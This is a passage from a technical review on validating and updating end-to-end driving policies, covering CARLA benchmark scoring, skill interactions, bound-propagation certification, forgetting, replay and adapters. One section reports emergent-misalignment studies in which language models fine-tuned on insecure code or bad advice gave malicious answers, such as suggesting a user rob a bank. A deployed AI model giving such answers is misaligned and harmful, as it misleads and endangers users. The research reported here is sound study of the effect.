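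If a journey required each of BLUE's five abilities once and the failures were independent, BLUE would complete it without an infraction only 19 per cent of the time (0.614 × 0.80 × 0.933 × 0.50 × 0.847 ≈ 0.19). So a policy can do much worse on a long journey than on any single test even if its abilities never interfere with each other. To find an interaction, researchers have to look for more failures than independence would predict.

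Validation also requires knowing that the policy itself produced the score. Most end-to-end policies output a path, which the benchmark's own controller turns into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that this controller often discards the steering implied by the policy's path and aims the car at the next point on the planned route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half the frames. When they disabled this override on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and the number of routes it passed fell from three to zero. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. A program that ignored all sensor data and drove towards the route points at 5 m/s scored 48.6.

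Ten routes are too few for precise scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also corrected the controller for only two older policies, so it is unknown how the correction would affect newer ones. They noticed that UniAD perceives and predicts well, but that its planner makes little use of those outputs.

Scores can also change without retraining. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a UniAD-based policy that rates possible speeds for safety and picks one. It passed 49.1 per cent of routes when it picked the median safe speed and 40.5 per cent when it picked the highest.

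### Long routes with many scenarios

Longest6 v2 is another CARLA benchmark, with 36 routes of one to two kilometres. Each route has 5 to 21 scenarios of seven types. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) and Ling and colleagues report results for the same policies on both benchmarks, and every policy scores lower on the long routes. Even the scores of the expert programs that generate training data fall from about 97 points to 73, although these programs read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator.

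Part of this fall follows from the scoring. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, so more scenarios mean more penalties. Suppose that each scenario on a long route lowers the score by the same average factor as on the short routes, independently of the others. A policy that scores D out of 100 on the short routes should then score about

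100 × (D/100)ᵏ

on a route with k scenarios. With k = 10, which lies within the benchmark's range, the formula fits both expert programs, PDM-Lite and LEAD. Only the other seven rows of this table therefore test it:

| Policy | Short-route score | Predicted for ten scenarios | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 97.0 | 74 | 73 |
| LEAD (expert) | 96.8 | 72 | 73 |
| TFv6, all sensors | 95.2 | 61 | 62 |
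| TFv6, cameras only | 91.6 | 42 | 43 |
| BLUE | 90.6 | 37 | 36 |
| CriticVLA | 88.0 | 28 | 34 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 24 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 20 | 22 |
| TFv5 | 83.5 | 16 | 23 |

Six of the seven policies do about as well as their short-route scores predict, or somewhat better, so longer exposure is enough to explain their lower scores. The exception is HiP-AD, which scores 7 instead of the predicted 24. Nguyen and colleagues note that its developers trained it on a different dataset, optimised for Bench2Drive, so it may have become good at short routes in particular. That would still be a serious problem for anyone who relied on its short-route score, but it isn't evidence that its abilities interfere with each other.

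The agreement in the other rows is only approximate evidence. The seven scenario types on the long routes may be easier on average than the 44 on the short ones, which could hide some interaction. Short routes can also miss problems. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained TFv5 on demonstrations that relied less on information its sensors couldn't provide, its short-route score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The formula predicts a gain of about three points on the long routes, but the score there rose by more than eleven, from 22.5 to 34.1.

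They traced some of the remaining failures to the route signal, a target point that marks where the policy should go next. If the point lay far away or behind the car, as it can in a roundabout, the planned path sometimes broke down completely. If it lay in the next lane, the policy steered towards it regardless of other traffic. These failures occurred in clear weather on quiet roads. An engineer who saw only the low long-route score might blame them on a combination of difficult scenarios rather than on the position of the target point.

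Shi and colleagues measured the share of long routes that policies completed without an infraction. None of the earlier policies they tested passed any. Independent failures could explain this, because a policy that passes 67 per cent of single scenarios would then pass only about 2 per cent of routes with ten scenarios, or less than one route in 36. Shi and colleagues' own policy, CLEAR, passed 25 per cent of the long routes and 69.5 per cent of the short ones. Even if every long route had only five scenarios, independent failures would predict a pass rate of just 16 per cent. CLEAR was trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the consequences of its own actions, and this may have made it better at continuous driving than its short-route score suggests. These results are only loosely comparable with other groups' results, since Shi and colleagues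 give SimLingo a driving score of 13 on the long routes, while Nguyen and colleagues and Ling and colleagues give it 22.

### Longer routes still, and how scoring distorts them

CARLA's Town13 test has 20 routes that average 12.4 km, with about 100 scenarios each. Its standard form bars developers from training on data from that town. PDM-Lite scored 36 on the test, whereas the multiplication rule would give it about 5. Bench2Drive deliberately collects difficult cases, so its failure rates may be too high for an average scenario on a longer drive.

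Collision counts support the same conclusion. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) measured 1.65 collisions per kilometre in Town13 for TransFuser++, another name for TFv5. That policy fails about a third of Bench2Drive's short routes. At that rate, with roughly eight scenarios per kilometre, it would be expected to fail 2.6 times per kilometre, though these failures include infractions other than collisions. Koran and colleagues add that one collision often leads to further penalties because the car gets stuck or runs out of time.

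An unfamiliar town also lowers the score, whatever the length of the route. TFv6 scored 14.7 on a distance-adjusted scale when its training included Town13 and 4.0 when it didn't. Bench2Drive's short routes don't test this because they use towns from the policies' training. Koran and colleagues compare this setup to an automated taxi service confined to a mapped area.

On routes this long, the usual driving score can even reward a car for stopping. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) models the penalties as a factor I for every kilometre driven. If a car stops after completing a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is proportional to

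x · I^(Lx),

which is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). For the paper's own policy, with I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, the best choice is to stop after 11.5 per cent of the route. CARLA later replaced the product of penalties with 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is their severity, such as 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. Ten such collisions now reduce the penalty factor to 0.125. If each one multiplied the factor by 0.6 instead, ten would reduce it to 0.006. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are therefore not comparable, and a near-zero score under the old formula doesn't show that a policy's abilities collapse when it needs several of them.

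Long routes mostly present scenarios one after another, so they show how failures accumulate over a journey, which separate failure rates predict fairly well. They are much weaker evidence about demands that coincide, such as a cyclist, a narrow lane and an oncoming car. A policy could match every prediction in the table and still fail whenever those three occurred together. Researchers could test a particular policy for this in simulation by staging the same encounters with one demand, with two and with all three. Developers would still have to show that the simulated failure rate is similar to the rate with real cyclists, cameras and traffic. Nguyen and colleagues used only recordings to test how well their training data transferred to real roads.

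### Driving with and without words

Ling and colleagues directly measured how one of SimLingo's abilities, generating text, affects another, driving. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, in which a language model takes in camera images and produces a driving path. It normally generates a sentence or two about the scene before choosing the path, but it can skip the text. The researchers drove it repeatedly over the Bench2Drive routes with and without the text, using the same weights. Generating text improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent, and made no clear difference on the rest.

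Generating descriptions improved SimLingo's driving on some routes and worsened it on others. Separate tests of its descriptions and of its driving without them would not have revealed this. Ling and colleagues then trained a small network, the gate, to control at each moment whether SimLingo generated text. The share of routes passed rose from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent, so the harm was largely avoidable once they had measured it.

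However, the gate doesn't transfer well. SimLingo passed 71.6 per cent of routes when it used a gate trained for CriticVLA, a related policy, and CriticVLA gained nothing from SimLingo's gate. Ling and colleagues conclude that whether text helps depends on the model rather than the driving scenario. If that also holds between successive versions of one model, a team would have to measure the interaction again after retraining.

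### Bounds between two test conditions

Tests of a single ability can also leave gaps between test cases. Testers might drive a car in clear weather and in thick fog, but they can't test every density of fog in between. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher at Western Michigan University addressed this gap in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), using small networks that only steered.

Ghalan and colleagues used two CARLA roads, a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter corners, but excluded the arterial's two intersections. A simulated Tesla Model 3 with one front camera drove at a constant 20 mph. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and a wider one on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between about 5,000 and 102,000 artificial neurons. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the car's centre could move 0.668 m (2.19 ft) from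 the middle of the lane before part of the car crossed a line.

To describe every strength of fog at once, they rendered a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same camera position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

They then used bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Consider a tiny network with the output

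y = 1 − max(0, 2s − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2s).

The output y is 0 at s = 0 and s = 1 but 1 at s = 0.5, so testing only the two ends would miss the peak. Bound propagation starts from the range of s. Each of the two max terms lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide, since y never falls below 0. CROWN, the method Ghalan and colleagues used, gives a tighter range by bounding each term above and below with straight lines. The first term is never more than s and the second never more than 1 − s, so their sum is at most 1 and y is at least 0. For a real network the bounds remain somewhat wide, and Ghalan and colleagues narrowed them by dividing the range of s into 16 pieces.

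To connect steering with the lane, they calculated how far a constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways in a time T:

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane. An error of about 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole 0.668 m. For each condition, they averaged the change in steering over the lap, 133 camera positions on the arterial, and divided it by this tolerance. The method certifies a network if the result stays between −1 and 1 for every possible choice of strengths.

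They also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The results were as follows:

| Road and network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear | Passed, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all four | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
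| Arterial, trained on all four | Passed, not certified | Passed, not certified | Passed, certified |

All four networks also passed in clear conditions, where the certificate means nothing because the calculation measures every change from the clear image.

The arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering change of 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog and 0.37 times at full low sun, so a calculation at those two strengths alone would have passed it. But the change exceeded the tolerance at lower strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 41 per cent fog and 1.87 times at 60 per cent low sun.

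The car had already left its lane on every lap in both conditions, so the calculation found no failure that driving had missed. It did show that a bound computed only at full strength would have missed one. The intermediate values don't explain the failed laps, because those laps took place at full strength, where the average change was within tolerance. Averaging over the whole lap may have hidden a large error at one bend. The fog result is also marginal, since the 1.01 would fall to 0.99 if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

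The arterial network trained on all four conditions showed the opposite disagreement. It drove safely in fog and at night, but the method did not certify it. No single strength pushed it beyond the tolerance, but Ghalan and colleagues found that it could reach about 1.2 if the strength changed in the least favourable way from one camera position to the next. CARLA can't render such a change along the road, although real fog comes in patches. In low sun, the same network received a certificate even though its worst lap used the entire 2.19 ft. The certificate limits only the steering change caused by low sun, which adds to the network's ordinary steering error.

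Ghalan and colleagues tested one ability, lane keeping, and left combined conditions to future work. Testing fog at night would need a second variable and new images, because whitening an image for fog and then darkening it for night doesn't produce a picture of a foggy night. Testing with a cyclist on the road would be harder still, because steering as the network does on a clear, empty road would no longer be the safe response.

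### Combining skills in language models and robots

Combinations of skills are easier to test in language models, because researchers can write thousands of prompts that each require a different set. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) picked several skills at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or illustrating a particular bias, and asked a model for a short text on a given topic that used all of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills out of 100, so a model can't have seen most combinations in training. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, did reasonably well with five skills, while other models that ranked highly on ordinary benchmarks did much worse.

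In the same year, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied how such combinations develop, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained image generators on simple objects with a shape, a colour and a size, then asked them for combinations missing from the training data. The success rate on a combination depended on the product of the success rates on its parts. If three parts each have a success rate of 50 per cent, the product is 12.5 per cent, but at 99 per cent each it is about 97 per cent. The combined ability can therefore appear suddenly while its parts improve steadily. The same arithmetic predicted most of the long-route driving scores.

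Later experiments suggest that practice in combining skills matters as much as practice with the separate skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of them. The model then solved new pairs and longer chains. Its skill at combining operations also carried over to a different task for which it had learned only the single operations. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found limited improvement on problems that needed two skills together. Both studies used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so they are better evidence about training methods than about what current models can do.

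Robots can also combine what they have learned. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied factors such as the table's texture and the type of object, without collecting examples of every combination. A robot trained this way succeeded in 77.5 per cent of attempts in new surroundings with combinations it hadn't met, compared with 2.5 per cent when the training data was collected without varying these factors. On a real robot, success also depended on a large set of earlier recordings. This gives carmakers a reason to expect that a well-trained network will handle many combinations that nobody tested, but a 77.5 per cent success rate is far below what a car needs.

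Averages like these can also hide unreliable individual cases. Wan and Wang found questions that models answered correctly under each disturbance alone but got wrong under two together. Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

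The exam doesn't combine skills, but it helps show how much a single pass reveals about reliability. If every attempt succeeded independently 97 per cent of the time, five in a row would succeed 86 per cent of the time. Question sets show that a system can score highly on single attempts and still fail often on slight variations of the same task. They can't supply a failure rate for a car, which has to act in real time and in conditions that its last action helped create. A braking system that succeeded in 97 per cent of near-identical encounters would still pass both runs of a two-run track test 94 per cent of the time.

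## Experiments on how training one capability affects others

Retraining a shared network on new recordings of cyclists may also change its other capabilities. Researchers have studied these side effects in small networks since the late 1980s, and more recently in language models, robots and driving policies.

### What one training step does to another task

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs a task. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises it fastest, so each training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for tasks A and B, and η the step size. A step on task A changes the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the loss on task B by about

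ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

Training on A improves B if the dot product of their gradients is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. Suppose a network has two weights, with gradients of (1, 0) for yielding to cyclists and (−0.5, 0.5) for lane keeping, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The dot product is −0.5, so a step on the cyclist data lowers the cyclist loss by about 0.1 and raises the lane-keeping loss by about 0.05.

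The formula is accurate only for small steps. If the gradient of L_B changes by at most β per unit of movement, the error is at most βη²|g_A|²/2. With β = 10, this bound is 0.05 in the example, as large as the predicted change. This gives a provable limit on the side effects of one step, but the limit is usually too loose to be useful for an update with tens of thousands of steps.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two tasks' gradients conflicting if the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. They argue that conflict does little harm by itself when a network trains on both tasks at once, but becomes damaging when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply, because a step then helps the task with the larger gradient less than expected and hurts the other task more than expected.

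Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B.

For the cyclist gradient this gives (0.5, 0.5), whose dot product with the lane-keeping gradient is zero. A step along it lowers the cyclist loss by only 0.05 but leaves lane keeping roughly unchanged. Yu and colleagues proved that for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, PCGrad reaches the lowest combined loss unless it stops where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Because the proof concerns only the sum of the losses, lane keeping can still get worse. PCGrad also needs data for both tasks at every step to compare their gradients, so a team that retrains only on cyclist data can't use it.

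*Recon* (2023) measured the angles between different tasks' gradients on several datasets, including street scenes, and found that PCGrad and similar methods did not effectively reduce conflicts. Its method gives each task its own copy of the layers where conflicts are worst.

### How features share dimensions

Inside a network, a feature such as "cyclist ahead" corresponds to a direction in the space of the numbers that a layer computes. Networks represent far more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a minimal network, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes with two equations:

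x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

Here f lists the strengths of M features, and the matrix W compresses them into N numbers, where N is smaller than M. The second equation estimates the original features from those N numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset.

Suppose that three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and b = 0. Each has strength 1 when present. The network then recovers the following strengths:

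| What is present | Cyclist | Narrow lane | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist and narrow lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition* recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when two occur together they weaken each other, and when three do they cancel out. Testing one feature at a time would not reveal this problem. The network packs features more tightly when they are rarer in training, because rare features seldom occur together and their overlap causes little error. A real network has thousands of dimensions and may not fail in such a regular pattern. The paper warns that some of the geometry it describes may be specific to the toy model.

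Training can also rotate these directions. If new data turned the cyclist direction 40 degrees towards the oncoming-car direction, the angle between them would shrink to 80 degrees, and a cyclist alone would also register as an oncoming car of strength 0.17. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes such disturbances as inevitable when features compete for the same directions, but they don't necessarily affect every feature. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one set of dimensions and "heads" and "tails" share another, so a change within one group can leave the other unaffected.

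### Forgetting, transfer and new mistakes

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described the most severe side effect, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task can lose its ability to do the first. This can happen even when the tasks are similar. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trained a simulated car to park in four layouts, one after another, that differed only in the angle of the parking space. Success in each layout fell as soon as training moved on to the next.

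Training on several tasks at once avoids this sequence, and the tasks may then help or harm each other. To find out which do, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, used about four million images of building interiors and five tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible sets of tasks. They then repeated the experiment with a larger network, and again with the larger network and 5 per cent of the data. The effects on edge detection varied most. This table compares networks trained on edges and one other task with a half-size network trained only on edges:

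| Other task | Small network | Large network | Large network, 5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
| Depth | +3.8% | +25.7% | −9.7% |
| Surface orientation | +12.3% | +71.6% | +52.1% |
| Keypoints | −5.3% | +61.1% | +55.6% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the effects in the small network were almost uncorrelated with those in the large one (r = 0.08). A carmaker that measured which capabilities help each other would therefore have to repeat the measurement after enlarging its network. The effects of surface orientation were more stable. Training it with another task improved that task in 15 of 16 networks, although surface orientation itself usually got worse.

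An update that improves a network overall can still introduce new mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. They trained two image classifiers of the same design on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they gave different results on 10.4 per cent of the images. If each model alone was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of all images and correct errors on as many. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3 per cent of images.

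Yan and colleagues reduced these negative flips by penalising the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one got right. In one comparison, the share of negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the share of flips to 1.70 per cent but needed 187 million weights instead of 12 million. These results do not prove that the remaining flips are harmless or that the next update will have as few.

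In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized the underlying problem as "changing anything changes everything". If the statistics of one input change, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too. Changes to training settings or the choice of data may have similar effects. They argued from engineering experience and did not measure how large such effects usually are.

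### Narrow training with broad effects in language models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect and also obtained it by training on incorrect advice in eight fields. Training on correct advice did not cause it. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

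Training a model on one subject can have a large effect on its answers about others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time when tested on 168 prompts outside those fields.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found that a feature they named the "toxic persona" had become stronger. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent, and weakening them brought misaligned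 models back close to normal. On this account, narrow training affects other behaviours because it strengthens a feature that many behaviours depend on.

In later work, the effect looks less uniform and harder to measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varied widely between questions. None of the other training schedules they tried clearly avoided it while learning the narrow task equally well. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples.

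Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, risky training misaligned the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the change in behaviour did not consistently coincide with the abrupt change in the weights that earlier researchers had linked to it.

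Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of coherent responses after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences. An earlier study found 4.0 per cent after training on malicious code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that these rates depend on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned.

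These experiments are good evidence that a team can't use the subject of the training data to predict which behaviours will change. They are weak evidence about how far a cyclist update would change a car's driving. Training on close passes could conceivably make a policy less cautious everywhere, but the language-model results don't establish that.

### Updates to driving policies

The most direct measurements for driving come from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*. They further trained two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one group after another. The planners receive a map and the positions of road users instead of camera images, so the study covers planning but not perception. The researchers tested each planner in closed loop on 56 simulated 20-second scenarios, eight from each group. To pass, the car had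 to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, drive in the right direction, and make some progress.

Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 scenarios and Diffusion Planner 48. In the main series of updates, the results changed as follows:

| Weights and data used in the updates | PlanTF: passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
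| Adapters only | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters, with replay of old data | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters, with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

Adapters are small trainable layers added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the new data, and gradient projection blocks changes along directions that earlier groups used. Replay and gradient projection protected Diffusion Planner well on these scenarios, but on a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight updated planners scored below the originals. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but still didn't beat the original planners' driving scores, so the sequence of updates explains only part of the problem.

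Many of the changes did not show up in the average pass rate. A single PlanTF update changed the result in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, or about 13 out of 48, while the overall pass rate in those scenarios fell by at most six percentage points. Over 12 series of updates, PlanTF lost 116 passes on groups it had already learned and gained 117, so the total barely changed. Some of these changes were due to chance in training, because two series that differed only in their random seed had different results in 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

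Training on one group, named for stationary vehicles, caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. With adapters alone, it lowered the planner's driving score by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When another group followed, training on that group largely repaired the damage, so the quality of the final planner depended on the order of training. The damage may also be partly due to the training recipe, which left out the weight averaging used for the original Diffusion Planner. The groups also do not isolate individual capabilities well, since in five of the seven, fewer than 5 per cent of the training examples had the type of scenario in the group's name.

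The open-loop results would have misled a release team. In 6 of the 12 PlanTF series, the final planner's paths were closer to human drivers' paths than the original planner's were, but the final planner drove worse in closed loop in all 12.

Bench2Drive's scores by ability allow a similar comparison for policies that drive from camera images. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) modified SimLingo so that the layers it uses vary with the scene. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a policy by reinforcement learning, first with a penalty for collisions and then with another for traffic-light violations. These are the percentages of routes passed:

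| Ability | SimLingo | SimLingo, modified | MindDrive, collision penalty | MindDrive, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 54.0 | 47.5 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Overtaking | 57.0 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 57.8 |
| Emergency braking | 88.3 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Giving way | 53.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Traffic signs | 82.5 | 80.5 | 56.9 | 58.4 |

The traffic-light penalty raised MindDrive's traffic-sign score by only 1.5 points, while its overtaking score fell by 13.3. The fall in overtaking corresponds to a drop from 32 to 26 routes out of 45, which could be chance. SimLingo's gain in overtaking depends on which baseline is right, since Ling and colleagues report 67.4 for the unmodified policy instead of 57.0.

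Some capabilities can also improve without an apparent decline in others. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that CriticVLA improved on its baseline by 19.3 points in overtaking and 7.3 in merging, with emergency braking unchanged at 88.3.

The effect of a new training objective can depend on how the network is built. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, training UniAD to score possible speeds on several criteria lowered its driving score from 45.1 to 40.5. The original planning head, the part of the network that outputs the path, compressed the whole scene into a single query. The same objective raised the score to 59.4 with a new head that had separate queries for each criterion.

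Joint training may also improve every task involved. *MMTL-UniAD* (2025) describes a network that performs four recognition tasks, including identifying the driver's emotions and the traffic context. Training it on one task at a time reduced performance by 4.0 to 6.1 per cent. Joint training also creates dependence between tasks, so if perception and planning have adapted to each other, later retraining only one may make the other perform worse.

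### How far replay limits forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for replay, which mixes data from old tasks into training on new ones. In its experiments, two large robot models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, learned sets of ten simulated tasks in sequence. Without replay, success on each task later fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. With about 20 per cent of each old dataset mixed in, it fell by an average of 2.7 points for GR00T and rose by 1.6 for Pi0.

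Large-scale pretraining made replay more effective. With replay of only 2 per cent of the old data, the two pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. A penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks was much less effective, with losses of 54 to 77 points. Replay has given more modest results elsewhere. *H2C* (2025) applied it to predicting other vehicles' paths and cut forgetting by 23 per cent on average. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found more forgetting with data from real robots than earlier studies found in simulation.

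Replay also protects mainly what the team thought to store. Li and colleagues kept an eighth group, high-speed driving, out of both training and replay. With replay, Diffusion Planner's average path error on the earlier training groups ended only 0.3 m above its lowest level, but its error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 to 7.9 m. More than half of that rise came with the first update, before replay began, and the switch away from averaged weights at that point may have contributed. None of these studies proves an upper bound on how much a system will forget, even for the stored tasks.

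### Reinforcement learning that stays close to the old policy

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a trained model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts and learns from their success or failure. The paper tested both methods on a language model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot model learning to pick up a can. When both methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old abilities, such as the robot's skill with drawers.

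Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended closely on how much the output probabilities of the old and new models differed, as measured by KL divergence. The divergence, calculated only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. When they constructed training labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

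"RL's Razor" proves, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning finds the solution to a new task that diverges least from the original model. It shows only empirically that smaller divergence on the new task goes with less forgetting. Two driving policies could have zero divergence on scenes with a cyclist and still steer differently on an empty road. A faulty reward can also affect behavior well beyond the trained task. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by rewarding a model for incorrect answers.

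*CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to driving. Its reinforcement learning penalises a policy for departing from a teacher, which starts as a copy of the original policy but moves slightly towards the new policy after each step. If the teacher kept 99.9 per cent of its weights each time, the original weights would contribute less than 1 per cent after 5,000 steps. The penalty therefore slows the policy's change but doesn't limit its total size, and it applies only in situations that arise during training.

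### What frozen weights guarantee

Freezing weights can guarantee that outputs stay exactly the same, but only if those outputs depend on no other weights. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, updated an end-to-end model from production cars using 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over. They retrained only the heads that propose and select paths. In simulations reconstructed from real scenes, the success rate rose from 70.9 to 81.6 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for direct imitation of the recorded drivers.

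The object detector and lane map in that model give the same outputs as before for the same sensor data, so a team could keep its old test results for them. Lane keeping, overtaking and yielding all depend on the retrained heads, and can change by any amount even though the rest of the model is frozen. Ren and colleagues reduced the risk of unwanted changes by altering the training targets only in the six seconds before a takeover and keeping the recorded driving as the target elsewhere. The success rate shows that the gains outweighed the losses, but not how many scenes the old model passed and the new one failed.

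Adapters have the same limitation when they stay active in every scene, and training few weights evidently does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The adapters Li and colleagues trained had only 0.61 per cent as many weights as Diffusion Planner, yet when the planner learned the stationary group, they caused 1.75 to 2 times as much damage to other groups as full retraining. LoRA, another kind of adapter that adds a small correction to existing weight matrices, also damaged the planner badly when it learned that group last, though less than the first kind did.

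Gradient projection comes closer to proving that new training leaves an old task unaffected. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every input that the old task produces, then (W + ΔW)x = Wx, and the layer's output for that task does not change. If every layer satisfies this condition, the network's output for the task does not change either. Li and colleagues could only approximate this condition. They protected at most 16 directions on each side of an adapter layer, estimated from up to 1,024 samples per group. In one run they examined in detail, the optimiser rescaled the steps after projection, and about 10 per cent of one part of the update ended up back in the protected directions.

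A separate adapter for each task avoids the approximation. When the cyclist adapter is off, the network uses its original weights and drives exactly as it did before the update. This guarantee depends on the component that switches the adapter on, which might mistake a roadside sign for a cyclist. It also doesn't cover lane keeping when a real cyclist appears, because the adapter is then active.

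## What approval tests and road records show

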